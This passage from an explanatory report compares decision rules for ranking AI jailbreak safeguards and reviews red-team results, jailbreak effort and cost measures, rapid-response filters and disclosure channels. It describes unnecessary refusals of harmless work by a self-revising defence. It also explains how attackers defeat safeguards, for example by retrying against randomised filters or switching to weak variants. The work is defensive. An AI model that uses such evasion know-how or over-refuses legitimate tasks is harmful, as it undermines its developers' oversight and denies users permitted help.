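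The last rule takes the worst average over all forecasts close to the central one. It is slightly harsher than Hodges–Lehmann for the same fraction, because it shifts share away from the attacks the safeguard blocks best. Y scores higher than X when δ is above about 0.13. This rule is useful when the forecast itself is in doubt, such as when the developer's detector misses some variants. As a guide to δ, the developer can add up the absolute differences between forecast and actual shares in past forecasts and halve the total. In the invented quarter used earlier to test forecasts, the no-change forecast was off by 15 points on this measure and the growth forecast by 5. The developer should choose Y if errors are 15 points and X if they are 5.

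### When one success is enough

The usual argument for planning around the worst case is that a single answer about a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster. But severity alone doesn't justify it. Suppose one attacker makes one attempt and picks a variant at random, in the forecast shares. X lets that attempt through 14% of the time and Y 22.5% of the time. X is safer however terrible the outcome would be, because the harm multiplies both numbers equally. (This changes if the most harmful requests mostly come through one variant, as in the earlier example with harm weights.)

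The argument becomes much stronger when attackers can choose their attacks and try again. Suppose an attacker tries A, B and C once each, and the attempts are independent. X stops all three only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for Y and 31% for Z, so the ranking is Y, Z, X, the same as under maximin. High stakes do matter, then, mainly because they tend to come with determined attackers.

### When every candidate can be broken

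Maximin can only separate candidates whose minimums differ. Test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that they often won't differ by much. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Some of these were universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without much reworking.

In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the think tank CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, AISI needed hours to jailbreak single exchanges and days to extend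 the method to agent tasks.

Some other tests in 2026 were more encouraging. CNAS also describes a January test of Anthropic's defences in which more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. In July, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models against combinations of 67 mostly public techniques. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

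The July result for Fable 5 doesn't contradict AISI's. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards between the two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra resisted adaptive attackers better than earlier models did. OpenAI ran that test itself, on the model without its production filters. These results show progress, but none of them is a government test in which a full system withstood the attacks.

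Suppose we add a variant D that gets past X, Y and Z 95% of the time and has a forecast share of zero. All three now have a worst case of 0.05, so maximin can't separate them. In practice the measured values might be 4%, 5% and 6%, and sampling noise would determine which ranked first.

The other cautious rules no longer agree. Hodges–Lehmann, like the switching formula given earlier, now ranks X first for any ε below 1. Minimax regret still ranks Y first, because all the candidates do equally well against D and so have no regret there.

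Hodges–Lehmann fails here if some attackers switch without finding D. They would move to whichever variant they know that the safeguard stops least often, which for X is C. Attackers who find D get through 95% of the time whatever the developer chooses, so the developer can leave them out of the comparison and apply the switching formula, without D, to everyone else. Y then beats X if more than about 14.5% of the remaining attacks are switched to another variant. The developer can still rank safeguards against ordinary attackers this way, but the ranking doesn't help in choosing one against the most capable attackers.

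### Measuring the effort it takes

Two safeguards can both fail eventually but differ greatly in how long they hold. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is probably the same result. Effort also depends on the type of harm. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

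Timm and colleagues expressed effort in dollars. They tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by experts | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
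| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary of the same work. It is a statistical lower bound for this kind of search, and a skilled attacker who adapts might spend less. Expertise clearly helps against the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, a random combination worked about 6% of the time and an expert's choice worked 77% of the time.

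Another measure, from *TRACE* (2026), divides the attacker's average effort per request by the success rate:

cost per success = average effort / attack success rate

Dividing this by the same figure for an unprotected model shows how many times harder the safeguard makes the attack. But the result can depend heavily on when testers give up. Suppose half of the requests succeed on the first attempt and the other half never succeed. If testers stop after 10 attempts, they average 5.5 attempts per request and succeed on half of the requests, which works out to 11 attempts per success. If they stop after 100, it is 101. The safeguard then looks nine times stronger, yet an attacker who tries each request once and moves on would need only two attempts per success. A fair comparison therefore needs the same stopping point for every safeguard, and preferably the whole curve of success against effort.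 OpenAI publishes such a curve for Astra, showing how often the model gives no unsafe help in n attempts as n grows.

Attempts can also differ in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the computing operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges success. They then found the point at which half of the requests had succeeded, within a limit of ten queries. Here are some of their results, in trillions of operations per request:

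| Model | Gradient search | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Never reached half | 21.2 |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189.0 | 24.5 |

Templates eventually succeeded on 99% of requests against the small Qwen2.5 model and 94% against the large one, so the two look almost equally weak if one counts only successes. But the large model took nearly three times as much computing to break. When candidates' worst-case block rates are all close to zero, the developer can still separate them by comparing the effort needed for the easiest attack on each.

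By that standard, the extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly better, because templates were still the easiest attack but took about 16% more effort. The training also introduced a weakness to gradient search. Against rewriting by another model, the original was safer when the attacker could spend little effort, and the retrained version was safer when the attacker could spend more. A ranking by effort can therefore reverse when the attacker's limit changes, just as a ranking by expected protection can reverse when the forecast changes.

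Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not use attacks adapted to the defences. The attacks also used little computing. Gradient search on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request, which would deter almost no one. *Fair ASR* (2026) also objects to this kind of accounting because it merges resources that have different practical limits, and because outsiders usually can't calculate the exact figure for a closed model. *Fair ASR* instead gives every attack the same number of calls to the target. For a well-defended commercial system, skilled people's time, which AISI's figures measure, is probably scarcer than computing power.

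### From testers' hours to expected harm

A developer who knows that a safeguard takes seven hours to break still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. The AI Security Institute describes this as the problem of finding both a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose an uplift model, which estimates how much harm an AI system adds to what people could do without it. The model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

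The method works like this:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. A partly useful answer earns partial credit.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that are awkward to test together with the rest. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep working, for example, but their clocks go forward by the time a separate team needed to get round a ban.
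4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
5. Experts estimate p(t), a novice's chance of causing the harm after working for time t. They make one estimate for a world without the AI system and one for the system with no safeguards.
6. The developer shifts the second curve to allow for the time lost to safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests per week, then:

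p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In words, someone who would have needed r/Q weeks to reach a certain chance of success now needs E(r) weeks more.

7. Experts estimate how long people would be willing to keep going. This gives a distribution, f(t), that Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay, with time as the currency.

If people make a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected harm is:

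R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for the protected system and subtracts R for a world without the system. The difference is the uplift, which the developer can compare with the most harm it will accept.

An invented example shows how this could rank safeguards. Suppose a novice's chance of success grows by 0.5 percentage points a month without AI and by 2 points a month with an unprotected system. Safeguard M takes a month to break and then no longer slows the attacker down. Safeguard N has no universal jailbreak, so the attacker has to work around it for every request, which makes the whole project take twice as long. The table gives the extra successes per 100 attempts caused by the AI system. It assumes that people who have only a month would work without AI rather than face M.

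| How long people keep going | No safeguard | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% one month, 30% three months, 10% a year | 4.05 | 2.35 | 1.35 |
| 90% one month, 9% three months, 1% a year | 1.94 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

N is better when many attackers are patient, because it slows them throughout, but if most give up early, M is better because they never get past it. A single block rate would not show this difference.

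The uplift model mixes the average with the worst case. Testers choose their own attacks and concentrate on whatever works, so the developer doesn't need to forecast attack variants. The developer still has to forecast how patient attackers will be, because the model averages over attackers with different amounts of patience.

That forecast is the weakest part of the method, because the developer can measure how long testers take but has to rely on experts' judgement for how long a would-be attacker would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but a widely shared jailbreak might attract more people and would reduce the time the next person needs to almost nothing. The method also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests, because a safeguard has little work to slow down.

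Attackers can also switch to another company's model, as Timm and colleagues warn. If a rival model with similar abilities costs $58 to break, a company that raises the cost of breaking its own model from $1,000 to $14,000 may prevent little harm overall.

### Choosing a safeguard at random

Game theorists have studied a related problem, called a security game, in which a defender has to protect several targets and an attacker can watch before choosing one. The defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker replies with the best attack against it. The policy can choose among options at random, so an attacker may know how often the defender uses each option without knowing which one is in use at the moment.

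Suppose the developer sends 7/8 of traffic through Y and 1/8 through Z, chosen at random.

| | Blocks of A | Blocks of B | Blocks of C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Z alone | 55% | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| 7/8 Y and 1/8 Z | 76.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The mixture guarantees a block rate of about 0.731, more than either safeguard guarantees alone, because Z is strong where Y is weakest. No mixture of X, Y and Z has a better worst case, because an attacker who splits attacks 5/8 to B and 3/8 to C limits both Y and Z to 0.731 and X to 0.638. Under the original forecast, the mixture lowers expected protection from 0.775 to 0.754.

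The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know which safeguard is active. An attacker who can tell, perhaps from the wording of a refusal, will use attack C against safeguard Y and attack A against safeguard Z. The block rate then falls to about 0.681, which is worse than using Y for everything.

It also depends on the attacker not being able to retry. Many filters always give the same verdict on the same prompt, so resending a prompt doesn't help an attacker when Y is the only safeguard. But if the developer chooses between Y and Z separately for each message, an attacker can resend a prompt until both have checked it, and it gets through if either one misses it. If their failures are independent, the two together stop only 44% of prompts that use A (0.80 × 0.55). Assigning each account permanently to one safeguard would prevent this, but only if attackers can't easily open more accounts.

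Security agencies have used these games outside AI. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began scheduling its patrol boats in the port of Boston with a system called PROTECT. The computer scientists Eric Shieh, Bo An, Milind Tambe and their colleagues described it in a 2012 paper. PROTECT chooses patrols at random but covers more valuable targets more often, and it allows for attackers who don't always make the best choice.

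The evidence for PROTECT was modest but useful. Earlier patrols had followed a weekly pattern, with much less activity on one day, and the pattern disappeared under PROTECT. A team of officials who took the attacker's point of view also judged the new patrols a better deterrent, but there were no terrorist attacks on the port, before or after, to test that judgement against. Defending a port is also easier than defending an AI service, because an attacker there risks arrest on the first attempt, while a user whose prompt is blocked can usually send another a few seconds later.

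### Matching the rule to the conditions

No experiment has compared these rules on AI safeguards, so the matches below are based on each rule's assumptions. One developer may need several rules. For example, it could rank safeguards against petty fraud by expected protection and safeguards against weapons development by how much effort it takes to break them.

| Harm per success | Attackers | What they can observe | Retries | Suitable rule |
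|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mostly casual, with habits the developer knows well | Little | Few | Expected protection |
| Low or moderate | Mostly casual, but poorly recorded | Little | Few | Worst mean over nearby forecasts |
| Moderate | Mixed, and some switch to what works | Which attacks succeed | Some | Hodges–Lehmann, with ε set to the switching share |
| Moderate or high | Unknown, as with a new kind of misuse | Unknown | Few | Minimax regret |
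| High | Skilled | The safeguard's weakest variant | Few, and the candidates' worst cases clearly differ | Maximin |
| High | Skilled | How often each safeguard is in use, but not which one is active | Costly, for example because a failure loses a verified account | Random choice between safeguards |
| High | Skilled and patient | The safeguard's weakest variant | Many, and every candidate eventually fails | Effort to break, with the uplift model |

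## Updating the ranking after deployment

Any decision rule can pick the wrong safeguard, and the harm depends partly on how soon the developer can correct the mistake. Unlike a vaccine maker, an AI developer can replace a filter while people are using the system, so it can update the ranking as new attacks appear.

### Two speeds

The value of a forecast depends on how fast attacks change and how fast the developer can change the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard blocks a share P of attacks just after an update, and that this share halves every h days as attackers find new methods. If the developer updates every T days and each update restores P in full, the average over the cycle is:

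average protection = P × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (ln 2 × T/h)

Here are the results for a safeguard that starts at 90% (the figures are invented):

| Time for protection to halve | Update every six months | Update every day |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 21% | 89% |
| Six months | 65% | 90% |
| Two years | 83% | 90% |

Daily updates help a lot only when attacks change quickly. In the ten-month record of 2023 jailbreaks, the detector that was never retrained lost only about five percentage points in nine months. At that rate, protection would take more than nine years to halve, and with updates every six months the loss would be about two points, but the attackers in this record were not responding to the detector.

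Updates also take time to build. If each one is based on attacks from d days before its release, average protection is multiplied by a further 2^(−d/h). With a one-month half-life, a developer who releases an update every day but needs two weeks to prepare each one gets average protection of 64%, compared with 89% without the delay.

A forecast has to cover the time from the latest data to the end of the next update cycle. For a filter with daily updates and a one-day delay, that is two days, and assuming that attacks won't change will usually be good enough. Refusal training changes less often, so choosing a training method requires a longer forecast. Forecasting helps most when attacks change noticeably between updates but fairly predictably. If nobody can predict the changes, the developer can only try to update faster.

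The time a filter takes to update can also change the ranking. Suppose filter F blocks 95% of attacks when fresh, but each update takes two weeks to prepare. Filter G blocks 85%, and each update takes one day. The developer releases an update every day in either case. If the block rate has a half-life of one month, G blocks 82% of attacks on average and F blocks 68%. If the half-life is two years, F blocks 94% and G blocks 85%.

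### Learning from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each new class after seeing a few examples, and rely less on building a safeguard that nobody can break. A few examples are too few to train a filter well, so a language model first writes many variations on each one, aimed at different harmful requests. Developers then train the filter on these variations and harmless messages.

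The researchers tested this with six known attack strategies on three models, each behind a filter that checks the user's message. They compared five ways of updating the defence, and retraining the filter worked best. Training it on one example of each strategy and up to 1,000 generated variations cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% when the same strategies were used on new requests, and by 93.6% when the strategies were altered. Across both tests, the retrained filter let through an average of about 1.3% of attacks with the variations and 12% without them. A method that wrote text-matching rules also did well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones.

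The altered versions represent attackers who adapt, but the researchers chose them in advance, so no attacker could study the updated filter. The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. False refusals hardly rose, but probably in part because the researchers trained and tested the filter on harmless messages from the same collection.

An update like this can resolve a conflict between decision rules. Safeguard X has the best average in the worked example, but it blocks only 20% of variant C. If retraining raised that to 70% without adding false refusals, X would match Y against C and beat it against A and B. X would then rank above Y under expected protection and tie with it under maximin, at least until attackers found another weakness in X.

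Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs many exchanges, because the developer may be able to step in before the attacker finishes.

### Defences that revise their own rules

Retraining a filter takes time, so some researchers have tried updating written instructions instead. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews each completed task. If the model judges the result harmful, it records what went wrong, and the system turns that record into a rule about what to look for and how to respond. The system groups related rules under more general ones and adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions before each new task.

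The researchers tested the system against two automated attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's replies. The table shows attack success rates, with the best of four other defences for comparison:

| Model and attack | No added defence | Best other defence | Self-revising rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
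| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The gains on DeepSeek are large, but the system's lead over the best alternative is mostly small on the other two models, which were already harder to break.

The researchers also tested how much continued updating adds on GLM-5.2. Without the defence, 23.4% of attacks succeeded over the whole run. That fell to 13.4% when the researchers froze the rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and to 9.4% when the rules kept changing. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early rules. Each test began with no rules and drew on a single benchmark, so later attacks probably resembled earlier ones more than they would in real use.

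A system that learns from failures can improve only after it has failed. In one run of 100 harmful requests, the earliest attacks succeeded while the rule library was still empty. Ten attacks succeeded in total, compared with 98 without the defence. Those ten took a median of 11.5 rounds, compared with three for the attacks on the undefended model.

The system can also learn bad rules from its own misjudgements. On a set of harmless tasks, a fixed set of rules lowered the model's score from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised unnecessary refusals from zero to 5.1%. When the system kept revising its rules during those tasks, the score fell to 63.1%, because the reviewer judged some legitimate steps harmful and the resulting rules blocked similar work. Le and colleagues also cite research in which attackers planted misleading records in an AI agent's memory. A developer could reduce both risks by testing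 each new rule on harmless traffic before using it.

### How new jailbreaks reach developers

Developers can respond only to jailbreaks they know about. They find some through their own monitoring and testing, and learn of others through bounty programmes, business partners and social media posts. Government testers also send them findings directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested OpenAI's biological safeguards continually, not only before launches.

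In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue that the channels for reporting jailbreaks work badly. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete reporting route. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

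Reports sent in other ways may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Futurism describes two other researchers who reported a universal jailbreak to several developers. Some developers did not respond, and others said the jailbreak fell outside their bounty programmes.

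Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help attackers, but this reason is much weaker after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy to end after a fix or a set period, with exceptions that let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Google has argued that separate disclosure programmes are the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for known jailbreak strategies, but they don't show that every jailbreak is easy to fix.

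In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988.

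Disclosure rules also affect forecasts. If someone reports a jailbreak that works on several companies' models to one developer but isn't allowed to tell the others, the others' forecasts will omit it. Developers and governments can also disagree about how serious a report is. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic called the problem narrow, while the US administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Anthropic's severity scale is meant to settle such disputes with a common standard.

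### How long a fix takes

Nobody publishes regular figures on the time between a report and a fix, which is one reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect them. The Fable 5 case has unusually clear dates. The US government restricted access to the model on 12 June, three days after its release, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic announced a new filter on 30 June, and service resumed the next day.

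Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The 18 days include discussions with the government, so they don't show how long the technical work took. Anthropic was also under much more pressure than it would be after an ordinary bounty report. It now plans to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

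Other evidence gives only rough limits on how long updates take. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private testing organisations began work on 3 June, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before the July launch, so each fix took at most about five weeks. A larger revision can take longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting and retraining Fable 5's biology filter so that it would allow more harmless research. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured all its safeguards instead of trying to patch it.

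Fixing a reported jailbreak may leave similar ones open. In OpenAI's own testing, its best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with safeguards on, and on none after further changes. But the AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute still expects further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which ordinary attackers can't. Davies, who works at the institute, says testers' methods have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved.

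After each fix for a jailbreak, a developer should measure the block rate on new variations of the jailbreak as well as on the reported examples. If the fix blocks only the reported examples, the developer should list the variations as a separate attack variant in the table of block rates.

### Checks that show the ranking has failed

After deployment, the developer can compare each input to the ranking with what actually happens. Suppose it has deployed X, expecting 60% of attacks to use A, 30% B and 10% C. The results below are invented and come from four separate scenarios.

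| Check | Result | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and forecast shares | C makes up 25% of attacks and A 45%, with or without X | Use the new shares for every candidate; Y now leads X by 76% to 75% |
| Actual and measured block rates | X stops 85% of A instead of 95% | Test every candidate again on recent attacks, and split A if X fails on only some of them |
| Successes from unlisted variants | 20 of 50 successful attacks fit no listed variant, when about 8 should | Add the new variants to the table and reserve a larger share for others |
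| Movement towards the weakest variant | C makes up 28% of attacks with X and 10% without it | Set the switching share to 20%; Y now leads X by 76% to 73% |

C becomes more common in both the first and last scenarios. In the first, it has grown everywhere, so the forecast was wrong for every candidate. In the last, attackers are moving to C because of X, so the new mix of attacks poorly predicts how well Y or Z would do. Comparing accounts with and without X shows which scenario is happening.

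The observed shares also vary by chance. If C's true share is 10%, its share in a sample of 200 attacks will usually be between 6% and 14%. A developer who changes safeguards after every small shift would often be reacting to noise.

When overall protection falls, the developer can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the block rates:

change in protection = Σ(new share − old share) × old block rate + Σ new share × (new block rate − old block rate)

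Suppose the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, and X's block rate against A falls to 85%. X's overall protection then drops from 86% to 73.5%. The change in shares accounts for 7.5 points of the drop, and the lower block rate accounts for the other 5. Better forecasting could have helped with the loss from the change in shares, and better testing with the loss from the lower block rate.

The expected eight successes from unlisted variants come from the share of the forecast reserved for them. Suppose the developer had reserved 5% and expected X to block half of those attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 25 from unlisted variants and 133 from known ones would succeed. Unlisted variants would account for about 16% of successes, or eight out of 50. A much higher figure means that new variants are more common than forecast, that X blocks them less well, or both. Testing X on the new attacks helps distinguish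 these explanations.

OpenAI already makes a similar comparison for ordinary policy violations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the last reply, and used these replies to forecast how often the new model would break each content policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the previous model in the same way and compared the results with that model's real record. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare violations.

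However, OpenAI could not properly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation method too much since making it. A developer who wants to check a ranking should keep the original forecast, variant definitions and grading method, even after adopting better ones.

### When detected attacks fall

Detected attacks can fall because attackers have moved to a variant that the detector often misses, so a fall alone does not show that a safeguard is working. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, and the detector catches 90% of attempts using A or B and 30% of those using C. Under the original forecast, it catches 840 attempts. If attackers then switch 400 of their A or B attempts to C, it catches only 600, a fall of 29%. But successful attacks rise from 140 to about 433, because X blocks C poorly.

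Detections may also fall because attackers have given up, moved to another company's system, or started saving their jailbreaks for a better model. Some may have split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. The threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes this possibility, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context. A drop in detections could therefore mean less harm or more, depending on the cause.

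A rise in blocked activity is hard to interpret too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company had made them stricter, so the increase does not mean that attackers became ten times more active.

A developer can check whether the detector has changed by regularly sending a fixed set of known attacks through the live system from test accounts. If the detector still catches the same share of these while detections from real users fall, the fall is probably not due to a weaker detector. This test can't show whether attackers have switched to new methods, so the developer also needs to review random samples of unflagged conversations and keep paying outsiders to look for new jailbreaks.
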